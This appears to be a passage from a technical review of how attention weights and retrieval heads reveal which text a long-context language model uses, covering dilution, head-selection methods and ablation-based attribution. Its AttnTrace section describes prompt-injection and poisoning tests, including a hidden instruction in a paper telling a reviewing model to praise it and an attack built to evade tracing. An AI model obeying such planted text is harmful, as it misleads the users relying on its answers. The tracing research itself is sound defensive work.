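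Most of what replaced it was content from wrong documents. With 10,000 documents, their combined contribution was 87 percent as long as the output vector, compared with 35 percent for the first token that all the documents share, so the thousands of small contributions clearly did not cancel out. The outputs for different questions also became much more alike. Their median cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) rose from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000. The model still gave 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it had not settled on one default answer.

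In the first row of the table, with 500 documents, the model was right almost every time and the gold document supplied most of the layer's output, but the median head gave that document only 3 percent of its attention. A few heads probably retrieved most of the information from the document, and the median hides them. Many of the others gave much of their attention to the shared first token. A weight of a few percent was therefore compatible with heavy use of the document, and the weights alone would not have revealed that use.

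### Why the gold document's own score fell

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dilution. With twenty times as many documents, simple dilution would cut the gold document's weight by a factor of about 20, but the typical weight fell by a factor of about 150.

Part of the reason is that the gold document's highest score in layer 19 dropped from 14.60 to 11.53, which doesn't fit well with the claim in the paper's abstract that the score stays high. The drop must have come from a change in the query, because documents don't attend to one another and their positions restart, so the gold document has exactly the same keys in a collection of 500 as in one of 10,000. By layer 19 the query depends on what the question's tokens gathered from the collection in earlier layers, and with 10,000 documents that was probably already an average of irrelevant text.

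A weaker query also lowers the distractors' scores. The paper's figures imply that the distractors' combined total in the softmax denominator rose by a factor of only about 1.4, although there were twenty times as many. This is a rough estimate, since medians over heads don't combine exactly, but it suggests that the damaged query did more harm in this layer than the extra documents did directly. Adding tokens leaves the ranking of the existing ones unchanged only if their scores stay the same, and in a model with many layers those scores can change.

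A document can also lose first place without any change in its own score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the gold document's score has a ceiling, while the highest distractor score keeps rising as distractors are added. If the distractors' scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 500 is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. The rise is slow, but a gold document that scores between those two values would usually rank first in the small collection and not in the large one.

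### Three attempted repairs

The researchers tried three remedies. The first was log scaling, the Scalable-Softmax method from the section on dilution, which they built into every layer during training. The second was a shortlist. In layer 16 the model ranks the documents by their summed scores, and from layer 17 on the question can attend only to the top 256. The third was a learned sink, an extra constant in the softmax denominator that lets a head produce a smaller output when nothing matches well.

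These are the percentages of correct answers in the largest collections, which had between 0.9 and 1.2 million tokens:

| | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With learned sink | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| With log scaling | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| With shortlist | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| With log scaling and shortlist | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

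The shortlist is the most informative of the three because it needed no retraining. The same model with the same scores went from 0.5 to 78.5 percent on HotpotQA once the later layers could no longer see most of the collection. The scores must therefore have already contained the information that the ordinary model failed to use.

Dilution may not have been the only problem. The shortlist contained 256 documents, the same number as in training, so the later layers may have improved partly because their input was closer to what they were trained on.

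On MS MARCO, the shortlist kept the gold document for 96.2 percent of questions, but the model identified it for only 18.8 percent. Ranking by similarity removes the easy distractors first and leaves the hard ones. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' warning that removing 90 percent of hard distractors may recover only a fraction of the lost performance. The dense retriever did only slightly better, so much of the remaining error probably comes from how similar the documents are.

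The sink was unlikely to help much, because it multiplies all the weights in a head by the same factor and so doesn't raise the gold document's weight relative to the other documents. At most, it can reduce the output of heads that attend to noise. The experiment is a poor test even of that, because the sinks were off during evaluation, according to the training details in the paper's appendix. The reported gains therefore come from whatever the model learned while the sinks were on.

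On LIMIT with 5,000 biographies (about 850,000 tokens), BlockSearch with log scaling and the shortlist gave correct answers 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for the dense retriever and zero for plain BlockSearch. Accuracy was still falling as the collection grew.

### Two maps of the same failure

When BlockSearch gave a wrong code at 10,000 documents, a map of attention weights would show almost no weight on the gold document. That would accurately reflect the document's loss of influence in this failure, since its content made up about one percent of the layer's output.

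Ranking documents by their attention scores before softmax would usually put the gold document near the top, but that isn't evidence that the model used it. The scores show only what the heads located. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs them, since a shortlist of the top-scoring documents works only because the scores still point to roughly the right place. An auditor who has to explain the answer needs the attention weights combined with the value vectors, which show what the heads passed on.

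The gold share is an incomplete measure of use. It covers one layer and one position, and it counts only what the heads read directly from the gold document. It misses anything the question's tokens picked up from that document earlier. Deleting the gold document and checking whether the answer changes (ablation) would be a more direct test. Deletion should make little difference when the gold share is 0.01 and the answer is already wrong, but with 500 documents it should change nearly every correct answer.

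### Larger models and ordinary inputs

BlockSearch is a very small model that does one task, and it was tested on up to 39 times as many documents as it saw in training. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that ranking held up better than attention weight in Qwen3-8B, a general model more than ten times as large. Qwen3-8B had to trace a path through a long list of links between points, one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, its accuracy at a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. Its retrieval heads still ranked the right link in the top 5 percent at most steps, but the total attention they gave it fell sharply.

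The top 5 percent is a lenient standard, since it includes 50 links in a list of a thousand. But Ye and colleagues also added a constant, log β, to the scores of the tokens that the retrieval heads ranked highest at each step. They did this in every head, which multiplied those tokens' weights by β relative to the other tokens. Results improved by up to 25 percent, in relative terms, on two sets of harder tasks at 128,000 tokens. The retrieval heads evidently ranked useful text highly when the rest of the model was underusing it, as BlockSearch's shortlist also suggests.

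A model can still answer correctly when it gives less attention to the relevant sentence, as Liu (2026) shows in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and Liu measured how much attention the eight most relevant heads gave it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error stayed near zero until that attention fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short input, and then rose steeply.

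Over 126,473 trials with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, attention on the sentence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in error, depending on the model, and the logarithm of the input's length explained 2 to 8 percent. This is weaker support for reading the weights than it looks, because most of the errors came from inputs with a second sentence that gave the river a different code. Nothing in those inputs marks which code is right, so even a perfect reader would often fail. In inputs without a second code, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation. Liu also notes that the evidence is predictive, because nobody changed the attention to see whether the error changed too.

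Neutral filler did not hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, which stayed at or above 96 percent at up to 32,000 tokens. Length by itself may matter more at a million tokens, but *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) reports that similar-looking text, not raw length, is the main obstacle to finding evidence in collections of up to 326 million tokens. The paper scores finding the evidence separately from answering the question, but it only checks which documents a system identifies and does not examine attention weights.

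Studies of sparse attention give a closer view of the inside of large models, but they measure which keys are selected rather than the gold share. *AttentionIndex* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on inputs of about a million tokens. At one typical setting, its faster index recovered about 90 percent of the keys that each model's own indexer would have selected. This shows how well the faster index reproduces the original selection, but both could miss the relevant passage. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) does test for relevance, and its indexer selected a planted line far more often than distractor lines. Selection only makes a line available to the attention heads, and the gold share would show how much of the line's content they then passed on.

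Models built for long inputs may not collapse as badly as BlockSearch. At 10,000 MS MARCO documents, Gemini 3 Flash answered 16.2 percent of questions correctly, and MSA-4B, an open model trained on much longer inputs, answered 16.0 percent. Both are close to the dense retriever's 20.2 percent, so the hard distractors could explain most of their decline without any dilution. Gollapudi and colleagues could not measure Gemini's gold share because Google does not give outsiders access to its attention weights.

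## Which heads show the passage a model used?

When BlockSearch answered correctly with 500 documents, the typical head gave the gold document only 3 percent of its attention, and a few heads probably did most of the retrieving. Averaging over all heads can hide those few. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose 13 of them each give half their attention to the passage the model is copying from and none to the paragraph before the question, while the other 1,011 each give 0.001 to the copied passage and 0.01 to that paragraph. The averages are 0.0073 for the copied passage and 0.0099 for the paragraph, so the averaged map wrongly ranks the paragraph higher.

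The obvious remedy is to look only at the heads that retrieve, but someone has to find them first.

### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, coined the term "retrieval head" and gave a test for one. They planted a sentence in a long, unrelated text, for example one that recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park to visitors to San Francisco. Then they asked the model about it and watched every head while the model wrote its answer. A head counted as copying a token if its highest attention weight fell inside the planted sentence, on the same token that the model was writing. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head *h* copied and *k* is the planted sentence, then

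$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, on inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

Only 3 to 6 percent of heads passed, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Just 0.1 to 0.8 percent scored above 0.5, according to the conference version of the paper (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Further training of a base model left its retrieval heads nearly unchanged, while the scores of unrelated model families had almost nothing in common.

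The researchers tested whether these heads matter by disabling them. A version of Llama 2 7B extended to 80,000 tokens found the planted sentence with an accuracy of 63.6 when the top 20 were disabled, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were disabled. These inputs ran to 100,000 tokens, the longest in the study. Mistral-7B also did worse on questions about recent news articles, scoring 32.3 with 100 retrieval heads disabled and 55.4 with 100 random heads disabled.

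Disabling a head shows that the model needs it, but not that its attention map is right. The model's mistakes are better evidence of that. When the model answered with the wrong part of the text, Wu and colleagues found the retrieval heads active but focused on the wrong section. When it made something up, the heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. A map of these heads could therefore have exposed both kinds of error, which a map of relevant text could not. This is promising, but the paper doesn't count how often the pattern held, so we can't tell how reliable such maps are.

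The test also credits a head only for literal copying. If the text says "the French capital" and the model writes "Paris", a head that attended to that phrase gets no credit.

### Heads that attend to relevant text

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. Their method, QRHead, scores a head by how much attention the question gives to a document:

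$$\text{QRscore}_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} a_{ij}$$

The inner sum is the total attention weight from one token of the question *q* to the document *d*, and the outer sum averages this over the question's tokens. If a question has two tokens, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on a document, the score is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues picked the heads with the highest scores on documents already known to be relevant. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to do this, and the method doesn't use the answer.

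Query-focused scoring finds rather different heads from copying-based scoring. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 heads were in the top 32 on both measures. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the planted-sentence test almost completely. Disabling the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they had been chosen using that kind of test.

Zhang and colleagues also used attention to pick out the relevant messages in chat histories. This comparison measures directly what averaging hides:

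| Heads averaged | Relevant messages found, Llama-3.1-8B | Relevant messages found, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6% | 83.2% |

Their ranking method also subtracts the score each document gets when "N/A" replaces the question. Like the dummy documents in the section on position, this removes attention that a document would get anyway, but it needs only one extra run because the real documents stay in place.

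The longest inputs had 128,000 tokens. At that length, heads the researchers chose using 32,000-token inputs worked almost as well on chat histories as heads chosen at the full length (85.2 and 85.6 percent), and somewhat worse on ranking passages. This is encouraging, but a million tokens is about eight times as long as the longest input tested.

These tests measure whether the heads find text that people have labeled relevant. A model can find that text and still use it badly, as happened when models of two sizes checked claims about whole books. The query-focused heads of Llama-3.2-3B put 94.6 percent of the relevant chapters in their top five, compared with 98.2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When each model judged the claims from its own top five chapters, the small one scored 24.4 and the large one 74.1, although their attention maps would look about equally good.

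### Different heads at every token

Both methods produce a fixed list of heads, based on what the heads do on average. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test separately to each token a model generated. When Llama-3.1-8B had to repeat a random string hidden in a text, about 13 heads were copying at any one token, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at some point.

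The researchers compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best copying heads. The overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.35. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, about 8 or 9 were in both. A map built from the fixed list would miss the other 4 or 5 heads copying the current token and include 11 or 12 that were not copying it. The active heads also changed from one token to the next, with an overlap of 0.28, so only about 6 of the 13 stayed active.

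A fixed list of heads should still be enough to find the main source of a long quotation, because some strong heads are active nearly all the time. Wu and colleagues counted 12 of these in the extended Llama 2 7B. The list is more likely to miss the source of a single name or number that the model took from somewhere else in the input, since the heads that retrieved it may not be included.

Lin and colleagues argue that the heads on the fixed list can't replace those active at a given moment. In a test with 5,000 tokens, disabling 20 active heads at each step cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero, even though several heads from the fixed list became active to compensate. But the test favors this result, because it disables exactly the heads that are attending to the right token and counts one wrong character in the string as failure.

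Their experiment with HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, is closer to what a reader of a map would want to know. They hid the documents from the model except for short stretches around the tokens that five chosen heads attended to most. They picked these heads in several ways and counted exactly correct answers:

| Heads that chose the visible text | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
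|---|---|---|---|
| Five predicted to be active at that step | 45.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Five from a fixed list | 39.8% | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Five random heads, new each time | 27.2% | 22.4% | 21.0% |
| None (no documents visible) | 25.2% | 18.4% | 22.0% |

In the two Llama models, retrieval heads picked far more useful text than random heads did, whether the retrieval heads were fixed or changed at each step. Changing them at each step worked better than keeping them fixed in Llama-3.1-8B but worse in the smaller Llama, and the gain was under two points in the other three models the paper tested. With ten heads instead of five in Llama-3.1-8B, the changing heads scored 28.6 percent, the fixed heads 28.0 percent and the random heads about the same. Adding even a few heads that aren't retrieving evidently hides the signal.

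For HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues replaced the copying test with the share of attention a head gives to the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens. An idle head can get a high score on this measure, which is the same problem that comes from dropping a sink and rescaling.

Choosing heads token by token is at least practical. A small network trained on the model's final vector predicted, with an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.86 across the five models, which heads were copying, so a mapping tool could choose heads without being given the right passage in advance.

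### What a head writes

An attention weight shows where a head reads, and multiplying it by the length of the value vector shows how much the head adds to the residual stream. Neither shows whether the addition favors the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure that directly. For a head that reads from position *j* while the model writes the answer token *y*, the contribution is

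$$\phi_j = a_j\,(v_j W_O) \cdot u_y$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j W_O$ is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the answer token's direction. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's direction, so $\phi_j$ is roughly how much the head adds to the answer's score by attending to position $j$.

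The paper illustrates this with two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki":

| | Attention weight on "Eiffel Tower" | Dot product of transformed value and "Yuki" | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 1.3 |

Head A gives the phrase nearly four times as much attention as Head B, so a map of attention weights would highlight Head A. But Head A's output is orthogonal to the "Yuki" direction, so it doesn't directly raise the logit of "Yuki". It may be passing on something else about the tower. Head B adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki", which multiplies the token's odds against any other token by about 3.7 if nothing else changes.

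Attention to the words "Eiffel Tower" can produce a person's name, probably because of mixing. If the text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, the vectors at "Eiffel Tower" probably contain information about Yuki that was added in earlier layers, and Head B can retrieve it.

To find retrieval heads, Gema and colleagues add up a head's contributions from the planted sentence and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere. In their invented example, the 12 tokens of the planted sentence add 4.7 points and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. Yet the rest of the text adds twelve times as much as the planted sentence. A high score therefore means that the head writes more towards the answer per token of the right passage, but most of its support for the answer may still come from elsewhere. In a million-token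 input, the rest of the text could add far more than the planted sentence.

They tested the method on NoLiMa, a set of questions whose wording doesn't match the planted sentence, so the model has to work out the connection. The inputs had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On this task, the best head's average copying score falls from 0.97 to 0.03, so the copying test is nearly blind here. The results for Qwen3-8B show how closely the answers matched the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers disabled the 50 top-ranked heads:

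| How they ranked the heads | Score with 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying a planted sentence | 0.292 |
| Attention to the planted sentence, minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the top 50 heads by logit contribution brought the score close to zero in five of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and to about 0.1 in the sixth.

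The third row of the table separates the effect of looking at what a head writes from that of comparing the right passage with the rest. Much of the improvement over the copying test comes from the comparison alone. Also taking into account what a head writes helped further in three of the six models and made little difference in two. In Gemma-3-27B, it gave a worse result. The score after disabling 20 heads was 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the heads chosen by attention.

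The method picks heads that raise the answer's score, so disabling them would be expected to lower it whether or not they specialize in retrieval. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that raise the score mainly from other parts of the text, and performance stayed about the same. Disabling the top heads also did little harm to arithmetic or to recalling facts from training, so these heads seem to be specialized for retrieval.

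A head's logit contribution counts only what the head writes directly towards the output. If a head in a middle layer retrieves the passage and later heads use the result, the measure may attribute most of the contribution to the later heads. In the Qwen3 models, all the top-scoring heads were in the last quarter of the layers or close to it. A map of logit contributions therefore shows the last step of retrieval better than the whole process.

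### Answers from several places

Gema and colleagues also disabled the same 50 heads on two tasks that require combining information. On MuSiQue, where the answer depends on facts in different paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, where the model has to track an object as characters carry it around, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. So heads chosen for a single inference also matter when a model combines facts. But on MuSiQue, disabling the copying heads lowered accuracy more than disabling the logit-contribution heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Combining facts seems to need literal copying as well as inference, so a map made from only one of the two lists would leave out part of what the model did.

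The method has a more basic difficulty with answers that draw a little from many places. If related text elsewhere also pushes towards the answer, the method subtracts more and the head's score falls. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss heads that gather such scattered information. For example, there may be no single passage that answers a question about how the tone of a long correspondence changed.

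Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads hurt Mistral-7B on mathematics and knowledge tests when it wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference when it answered directly. The heads were evidently fetching material for the intermediate steps. An attention map of the final answer token could therefore mostly highlight the model's own reasoning, and a reader would need the maps for the earlier steps to trace the answer back to the documents.

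### Boosting the text that the heads select

If retrieval heads pick out useful text, giving that text more attention should improve the answers. The DySCO results from the previous section, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, support this. To choose the text, DySCO averages the attention of the query-focused heads before each new token and blends in their selections from earlier steps. It then selects the tokens that together hold 95 or 97.5 percent of that attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.

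Ye and colleagues also tried choosing the tokens with random heads, and choosing them once at the start instead of at every step. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| How the boosted tokens were chosen | LongBench v2 (64,000 tokens) | Tracing a path (16,000 tokens) | Multiple-choice questions (128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Query-focused heads, once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
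| Query-focused heads, at every token | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |

This is causal evidence that the choice of heads matters, because the researchers changed the attention and the answers improved. The choice matters most in the path task, where the relevant link changes at every step and random heads gave almost none of the gain. On the other two tasks, random heads gave at least 40 percent of the gain, so part of it doesn't depend on which heads are chosen.

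But the experiment is also evidence against treating these heads as a record of what the model used, because the unmodified model was probably underusing the text they selected. The selection can also be up to 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, which is far too long for someone who wants to check one sentence.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used the same idea in training. They generated answers with a model and with a second version whose copying heads they disabled, then trained the model to prefer its own answers over the second version's. At 128,000 tokens, the longest input they tested, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of long tasks rose from 46.4 to 48.7, and its score for citing sources rose from 3.1 to 5.3. Disabling random heads instead raised these scores only to 47.0 and 3.9.

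Qwen3-8B improved by less than a point at that length, and random heads did slightly better. Ma and Okazaki link this result to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads. Lin and colleagues found that 415 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads copy at some point, which fits this explanation. A short list of heads probably captures less of the retrieval in such a model.

### Citations from a single head

*Reading Citations from Attention* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, uses one retrieval head to produce citations. The method uses 200 sample questions to find the head whose strongest attention most often lands on the source sentence closest in meaning to what the model is writing. The model then answers normally. For each clause of the answer, the method adds up the head's attention on each source sentence and cites the sentences that get more than half as much as the top one. If the attention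 is too spread out, the method cites nothing.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each clause. On a scale from 0 to 100, citations taken from attention weights scored 82.7 to 86.4 across four models, while citations found afterward by matching each clause to similar sentences scored 65.8 to 68.2. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with its written citations and 86.4 with those from its attention. For Qwen2.5-7B, using the top ten heads instead of one lowered the score from 82.7 to 81.2.

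In one example, the question was which city a Babylonian panel with a striding lion came from. One source sentence placed the panel near the Ishtar Gate, and another, hundreds of sentences away, placed the gate in Babylon. The head attended to both while Qwen3-8B wrote its one-sentence answer. The matching method cited nothing because no single sentence resembled the whole answer. One head can sometimes recover both steps of an inference, but less reliably than it can find a single source. Qwen2.5-7B's citations scored 87.3 on English and Chinese questions about one document but only 67.9 on HotpotQA.

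The longest of the test's five parts averages 35,571 words or Chinese characters, well short of a million tokens. The method also rescales the head's attention over the document alone, which discards any attention on the beginning marker. That attention could be a useful warning, since Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads attend to the first token when a model's output was made up. The rule against spread-out attention catches some of these cases, but it misses those where the little attention left on the document falls on a single sentence.

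The larger problem is that the paper describes its citations as a trace of the evidence the model used, but GPT-4o scored only whether the cited sentences supported the answer. The method also chooses its head because it points to sentences that resemble the answer. As in the Berlin example from the first section, a model could answer from its training while attending to a supporting sentence, and GPT-4o would still give the citation full marks. The paper doesn't report removing the cited sentences to see whether the answers changed.

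## How well do attention-based attributions predict the effect of removing text?

A retrieval head can attend to a sentence that supports an answer even if that sentence didn't cause the model to give the answer. To find out whether attention weights track causes, researchers have to compare them with the effects of removing text (ablation). Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ablation to train a method that learns how much to rely on each head.

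### One coefficient per head

Their method, AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), gives every head *h* a coefficient θ and scores a source *s*, such as a sentence or passage, with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

Here $A_h(s)$ is the total attention that head *h* gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. In this invented example with two heads, the two methods disagree:

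| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2.0 | 0.1 | | |
| Attention on passage A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | **0.605** |
| Attention on passage B | 0.02 | 0.60 | **0.310** | 0.100 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples, with 32 random ablations of each. Every ablation hid about half of the tokens by blocking attention to them in all heads and layers. The researchers trained the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens rose and fell with the probability of the original answer. Because no other position could attend to a hidden token, the measured effects include its indirect influence through other positions. The coefficients can therefore correct for mixing, but only on average over the training examples.

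AT2's training criterion is a correlation, which stays the same if every score doubles. Its scores can therefore be used to compare sources within one input, but they don't estimate how far the answer's probability would fall if a source were removed. This partly protects AT2 from dilution, but dilution affects some heads more than others, so coefficients learned on short inputs may combine the heads in the wrong proportions on long ones.

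Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarized news articles and answered questions about Wikipedia and web passages. They also traced a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers back to the reasoning it had written. On both the top-*k* drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 beat plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as *ContextCite*'s approach, which fits a separate model to many ablations of each input. Plain averaging did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, plain averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted tokens related to the answer.

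Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Training AT2 takes as much compute as 64,000 runs of the language model, but only has to be done once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Fitting a separate model to each input takes at least 32 runs to reach similar quality.

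These results are good evidence that attention weights contain much of the information needed to predict the effects of removing text, provided we know which heads to rely on. They can't show that removal is the right standard, because AT2 is trained on the same kind of removal used to test it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two limits of the method. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent passages that matter only in combination. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text that supports both. AT2 could then credit a passage about dogs for the word "cat", although removing that passage might make "cat" more likely.

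### Finding planted text

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, also called AttnTrace, for finding the text an attacker used to trick a model into a wrong or harmful answer. The method starts from the plain average over all attention heads and makes two changes.

The first change is to score each passage by its five most-attended tokens instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues noticed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often periods, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. If so, some attention sinks in the middle of a text carry useful information. Scores based on 5 to 10 tokens worked best, and accuracy declined gradually as more tokens were included.

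The second change deals with attention that is split among several passages. If *m* tokens have identical keys, none of them can receive more than 1/*m* of a head's attention, so five copies of a planted instruction each look weaker than one copy would. To check this, the researchers replaced ordinary passages with planted ones, keeping the input length fixed so that a longer input couldn't explain the result. The highest weight on a planted token fell as the number of planted passages rose.

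AttnTrace therefore measures attention on 30 random subsets of the context, each containing 40 percent of the passages:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{b=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}[C \in S_b]\; e_b(C)$$

The indicator is 1 if passage *C* is in subset $S_b$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_b(C)$ is the average weight on the passage's top five tokens in that subset. If five of 50 passages are planted, each planted passage shares attention with four other planted passages in the full context, but with only about 1.6 on average in the subsets that include it. A small weakness of the formula is that it divides by 30 regardless of how many subsets include a passage, so a passage that happens to be in 15 subsets scores two thirds higher than one that gets the same attention but is in only 9.

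Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In the HotpotQA test, five of the 50 passages contained false information written to produce a particular wrong answer. In the MuSiQue test, a text of about 11,000 words contained the same inserted instruction in five places. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of those five that were planted.

| Method | Precision, HotpotQA | Seconds, HotpotQA | Precision, MuSiQue |
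|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.99 |
| TracLLM (a search using many ablations) | 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.94 |
| Giving the model one passage at a time | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 170.2 | 0.72 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.17 |

On HotpotQA, recall (the share of planted passages that a method found) equals precision because both are out of five. AttnTrace was clearly the most accurate method there, and much faster than the methods that need many ablations. Its lead is less impressive on MuSiQue, where giving the model each passage alone and checking how likely it was to produce the same answer reached 0.94 without using attention weights.

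AT2 did better than plain averaging on all three sets with planted instructions but worse on all three with planted falsehoods. Wang and colleagues attribute AT2's weaker results to split attention and to coefficients that don't suit every task. Of these, only the coefficients could explain why AT2 did worse than plain averaging, since split attention affects both methods. Passage length is another possible reason. AT2 normally sums the attention on a passage's tokens, while the plain average in this comparison divides by the number of tokens. Summing favors long passages in the tests with planted falsehoods but makes no difference in the tests with planted instructions, where every passage has 100 words.

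### Planted text and predicted removals

The last row of the table shows that this test differs greatly from the one AT2 was designed for. Removing one passage at a time measures the exact effect of each removal, but it finds the planted text least often because, when one planted passage is removed, the other four still produce the wrong answer. A method that predicted single removals perfectly would therefore fail this test, and passing it doesn't show that a method predicts removals well.

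The two tests agree more closely when a group of passages is removed. With three planted instructions in each MuSiQue text, Llama gave the attacker's answer in 77 percent of cases. This fell to 1 percent after Wang and colleagues removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. The drop is causal evidence that the group contained what produced the answer, but it doesn't show which passages in the group mattered.

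They also traced answers from models whose attention weights they couldn't see, using Llama's weights instead. For GPT-5's answers, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.92, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.93 for Llama's own answers. In another case, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and Llama's attention ranked the segment containing the instruction first in 36 seconds.

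That is very useful for investigating attacks. But Llama's attention can't show what happened inside GPT-5, so a method can pass this test by finding text that would lead most models to the same output, even if it isn't faithful to the model that wrote the answer. When two legitimate documents both contain the answer, different models may rely on different ones, and another model's attention map can't show which one GPT-5 used.

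An attacker might also try to write text that controls the answer but receives little attention. Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace withstood an attack optimized to do this. That is somewhat reassuring, since Pruthi and colleagues had trained classifiers that used gender while giving it little attention, though those researchers could change the model itself.

### Tests with a known source

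A stricter test needs inputs where researchers know which text the model used. Sun and colleagues built them from false statements. They first asked a model a question without any context, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. Then they added a passage that placed the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the passage rather than from its training.

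The study compared four ways of highlighting tokens, using five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One replaced each token with a blank and measured the change in the answer's score. Another used integrated gradients. The other two displayed the attention weights of a single head. One of these picked a head from the last layer, while the other, MechLight, searched all layers for the head that most favored the model's answer over its competitor.

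The score was one divided by the rank of the answer token, so a token ranked first scored 1 and a token ranked second scored 0.5. With one passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for replacing tokens, while the last-layer head averaged 0.147. With two conflicting passages, MechLight averaged 0.526 and the last-layer head 0.162. Both attention-based methods show the weights of one head, so most of the difference between them comes from the choice of head.

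Even MechLight gave readers limited help in telling which passage the model had used. When two passages gave different answers, its top five highlights removed about 25 percent of that uncertainty. Some of its advantage may also come from how the attention head is chosen, which requires knowing the competing answers and which of them the model gave.

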